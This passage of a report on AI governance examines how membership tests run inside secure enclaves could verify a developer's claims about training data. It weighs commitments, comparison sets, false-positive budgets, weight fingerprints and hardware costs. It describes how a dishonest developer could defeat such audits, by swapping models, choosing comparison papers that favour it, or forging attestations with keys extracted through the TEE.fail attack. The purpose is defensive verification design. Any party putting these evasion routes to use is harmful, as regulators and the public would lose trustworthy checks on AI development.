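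The test was weaker on problems that the earlier checkpoint could already solve, since the model had little left to learn from them. The best results also relied on labelled examples of used and unused problems from the same source. A developer's records would contain both the labels and the earlier checkpoint, which outsiders rarely have.

To check an exclusion claim, the record would have to include everything the model read and wrote, not just a list of problems. A model that practises using a search engine may read restricted papers online during training, and another model that grades its answers may quote them. Even a log that nobody has altered can be false. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log of every step in two small reinforcement-learning environments, which could be regenerated exactly from the stored seeds. According to the paper, this shows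 that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it.

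## Running the tests inside an enclave

No published pilot appears to have run a membership test inside an enclave. The closest work is a prototype for running benchmarks, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which put an open model and a set of test questions into an enclave, ran the questions and released one signed score. A membership test could use the same protocol but would also need rules for the comparison set, the threshold and repeated attempts.

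### One session, step by step

Suppose the government tests the developer's claim that it did not train on the restricted biology dataset. The table shows which steps of a test session come from Schnabl and colleagues' description and which are inferred from the statistics.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Both sides agree on the program that will run | Schnabl and colleagues |
| They fix the score, the threshold, the smallest use that matters and the rule for choosing comparison papers | inferred |
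| The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and checkpoints, and the government to its papers | inferred |
| The enclave starts and signs a measurement of its program, which both sides check | Schnabl and colleagues |
| Each side sends its files, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them | Schnabl and colleagues |
| The program checks the files against the commitments and draws a random sample of papers | inferred |
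| It checks the comparison set, scores the papers and runs the test | inferred |
| It releases one result, signed together with fingerprints of the model, program and papers | Schnabl and colleagues |

In the published protocol, the enclave fingerprints the files when they arrive to prove which files it tested. Commitments made earlier stop either side from changing its files at the last minute. Without them, the developer could train the model to forget the papers after hearing that a test was coming, and the government could swap in comparison papers that the model predicts badly. Each commitment should cover a secret random number as well as the files. Otherwise, the developer could fingerprint papers it already has and look for matches.

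Neither side should control the random sample. Each can choose a number and commit to it before either reveals theirs, and the program can then combine the two numbers into a seed.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a model owner should release the key to its weights only after accepting the enclave's signed measurement. The request for that measurement should contain a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old signed measurement.

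### What secrecy gives the test

An enclave lets the program read token probabilities and checkpoints without showing them to the verifier. It also hides the test documents from the developer, so the government can test papers that it would never send to an AI company, and the publisher can use unpublished articles for comparison. If the developer doesn't learn which papers the program sampled, it can't train the next model to do badly on just those.

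However, running the tests in an enclave cannot fix low statistical power or a badly matched comparison set. It would also make a mismatch harder to notice, because neither side could read the other's documents.

### Who supplies the comparison documents

*RepoMark* (2025) points out that a real audit starts with no documents labelled as members or non-members of the training data. Someone has to supply documents that the developer did not use, and each side has a reason to choose them badly.

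A developer that falsely claims to have excluded restricted papers from training would want comparison papers that its model predicts well. The simplest way to get them is to train on the supposed non-members as well as the restricted papers. The average difference between the groups would then be close to zero, and the test would clear the developer. A developer that falsely claims to have included certain articles would want comparison articles that its model predicts badly.

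The developer cannot have trained on papers that the government never released. But a government that wants to accuse the developer could pick unreleased papers that are badly scanned or oddly written, which would make the restricted ones look familiar to the model by comparison.

Withholding a random sample before release solves most of this if nobody controls the selection. The owner may not yet know which developers it will test, so it could commit to the whole collection and then pick the sample using a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw.

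If the data is already in circulation, it is too late to split it. Each side could instead bring a comparison set, and the program could give a firm verdict only if both sets produced the same result. The developer's set would probably favour clearing the developer and the government's would probably favour accusing it, so agreement would be fairly convincing. Each side could also write a program that inspects the other's documents inside the enclave and releases an agreed summary, much as OpenMined's evaluator searched data they could not read.

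### What should leave with the verdict

Suppose the enclave releases only the words "dataset used, p below 0.001". It would release the same words if the developer had used the papers or if the comparison papers were simply newer. With public documents, a critic could expose the second case by running a blind baseline. Here no outsider has both sets, so the agreed program has to run the checks itself:

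- *Blind baseline:* a classifier tries to separate the two groups from their text alone.
- *Placebo test:* the program runs the same test on a checkpoint from before the developer could have used the papers, where it should find nothing.
- *Positive control:* the program tests papers that the developer certainly used, to show that it can detect the kind of use in question.
- *Overlap check:* if the developer has supplied its training data, the program searches it for near-copies of the comparison papers.

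A failed blind baseline check should cancel the test, but passing is only weak evidence that the two groups match. With 1,000 papers in each group, the baseline's AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so the check could miss a mismatch large enough to cause frequent false alarms.

The placebo test is more direct because it uses the model's own scores. It would show whether the restricted papers were easier to predict from the start, but it would miss any advantage they gained later from related text.

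Each extra output could also leak information. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends very small outputs, because a dishonest device could hide secrets in any digits it is free to vary. One protocol it cites returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A training data test could similarly report that the claim is supported, contradicted or unresolved, or that the test was invalid. With a pass or fail for each of the four checks, the output would total six bits. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a pass, including how much power the positive control must show.

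### Repeated tests

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one test. If a developer that used none of the data faces $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k.$$

For 20 tests this is 64%. Tests that share a comparison set are not independent, so one bad set could make all 20 wrong.

The usual remedy is to divide the allowed false-positive rate among the tests. If each of 20 tests has a false-positive rate of 0.25%, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold requires more documents. Under the conditions of the OLMo 2 experiment, a test would need 27 pairs instead of 13 to have an 80% chance of detecting the use of a whole collection.

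Repeating an exclusion test helps a dishonest developer. In the earlier example, a developer that used exactly a tenth of the papers has a 5% chance of passing each time. After 14 independent attempts, it would have a 51% chance of passing at least once, and could show only the passing result.

Schnabl and colleagues publish signed results in a public log. For these tests, the log should also record each session as it starts, so that nobody can hide an unwelcome result by shutting the machine down. An abandoned session would then count against the error budget.

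Crashes also threaten privacy. Cankaya notes that a deliberate device failure can leak one bit, and suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. Some faults will be accidental, so treating each one as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

Even an honest verifier would gradually learn who supplies the developer's data by testing a different publisher's catalogue in each session. The agreement therefore needs to limit which collections the verifier may test and how often.

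### Tying the tested weights to the deployed model

A developer could submit a model trained without the biology papers for inspection and give its customers another model trained with them. The tests in the enclave would correctly clear the first model, but the result would not apply to the second.

The signed result contains a fingerprint of the tested weights, which helps only if someone can compare it with the model in use. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the deployed model also runs in an enclave, which won't start if the weights don't match the fingerprint in the log. Each reply comes with a signature linking it to the audited model. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), also links the model to its training data. Training a small image classifier inside an enclave took about nine minutes, and signing the proof of which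 dataset was used took about five milliseconds. If a frontier developer could train this way, a verifier could search the attested data and would have much less need for membership tests.

Most commercial services don't offer such signatures yet. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights. According to the same summary, current methods make it feasible to prove which version of a model is running.

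Without signatures, a verifier could collect replies from the public service and check inside the enclave whether the tested weights reproduce them. By the sampling formula Cankaya uses, if 300 randomly chosen replies all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of replies come from another model. The replies have to come from ordinary traffic, since a developer that recognised the verifier's prompts could send them to the clean model. Small numerical differences between machines also make exact reproduction difficult.

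Changing a single weight in a model changes its fingerprint, so the original fingerprint no longer matches once a developer compresses the model or trains it further, even if the developer is honest. For compression, Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave produce the smaller model and sign that it came from the original. After further training, the verifier needs a new test or a record of what the developer added. Gloria Z warns that if a badly designed fingerprint leaves out some property of the model, two models that behave very differently could have the same fingerprint.

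The match also covers only the deployment that someone checks. The same hardware could run a second virtual machine with another model, and the first machine's attestation would not reveal it. Verifying a claim about every model a developer runs therefore requires an account of all the developer's computing, which a membership test can't provide.

### The hardware in 2026

Current confidential computing can attest to which program and model a machine loaded. The AViD summary said in May that the technology was typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

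Newer hardware has probably removed that limit for testing a finished model. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, barely enough for a model with ten trillion parameters at two bytes each. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every connection between its processors. In October, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run protected workloads on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A verifier could therefore ask for a test on a machine outside the developer's control.

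The test machine's location matters because someone with physical access can attack it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a secret signing key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With that key they could forge attestations, and they passed NVIDIA's confidential computing check while running the work without protection. A developer that owned the test machine could do the same and sign a passing result for a test that never ran.

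Intel has said it can't fix this with an update to current processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the machine is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. They attacked Intel and AMD chips, so their results do not show whether Vera Rubin racks, which use NVIDIA's own processors, have the same weakness.

Simpler mistakes can also defeat attestation. Gloria Z describes settings that affect a program but are missing from its signed measurement. In a membership test, such a setting might change the threshold or point to a different comparison set without invalidating the signature. The whole system also depends on the chip maker, because anyone with access to its signing keys could produce a convincing attestation without having the chip, and rival states are unlikely to accept that dependence.

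#### A cluster that both sides secure

Baker et al. and Harack et al. both propose machines that the prover and verifier inspect and guard together. Cankaya's version does not require a chip that both sides trust. It uses three small clusters in the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Their only outside connections are a few monitored links. All three clusters receive the same inputs and run the same test. A result leaves only if their outputs agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

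The clusters might need only about three racks in total, so guards could watch them much more closely than a whole data centre. The weights would not leave the building, even encrypted. But each side's machine would receive the other's secrets, including the restricted papers, so the controls on what leaves would have to protect both sides.

Cankaya also suggests hiding the intended result from fast but untrusted chips. For a membership test, the program could shuffle the papers and hide which group each one belongs to. This would make it harder for a tampered chip to change only the restricted papers' scores, though it might still identify those papers from their contents.

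Nobody has built such a cluster for AI verification. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules about data centre computations within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### What 1,000 documents would cost

Scoring a document requires one forward pass, in which the model calculates the probability of each token. This takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, compared with about six for training.

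Suppose the verifier tests 1,000 biology papers against 1,000 comparison papers, each 10,000 tokens long, on a model with a trillion parameters and on one reference model of the same size. The total is

$$2 \times 10^{12} \times (2{,}000 \times 10{,}000) \times 2 = 8 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. By NVIDIA's figures, a Vera Rubin rack can do $2.88 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the test achieved 30% of that, it would take about 15 minutes.

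Because Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors, it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The team also had to compress the 8-billion-parameter model to four bits per weight, which could obscure the small differences in probability that a membership test measures. They expect an enclave with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected computing. Even if it were also five times slower, the 15-minute test would take only about 75 minutes.

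Training a reference model takes much more computation. Repeating the last 1% of a ten-trillion-token run would take $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 7,500 times as many as the scoring. The same rack would need about 80 days for that and about 22 years to repeat the whole run.

Using a saved checkpoint avoids this burden. For fine-tuning data, Ilić and colleagues' checkpoint-based method identified 14.0% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. For data from a late stage of pretraining, using a checkpoint requires a larger sample. By the earlier estimate, ruling out use of a tenth of the biology dataset would take about 8,700 pairs. The rack could score them in a little over two hours, but the government would have to find that many comparable papers that the developer had never used.
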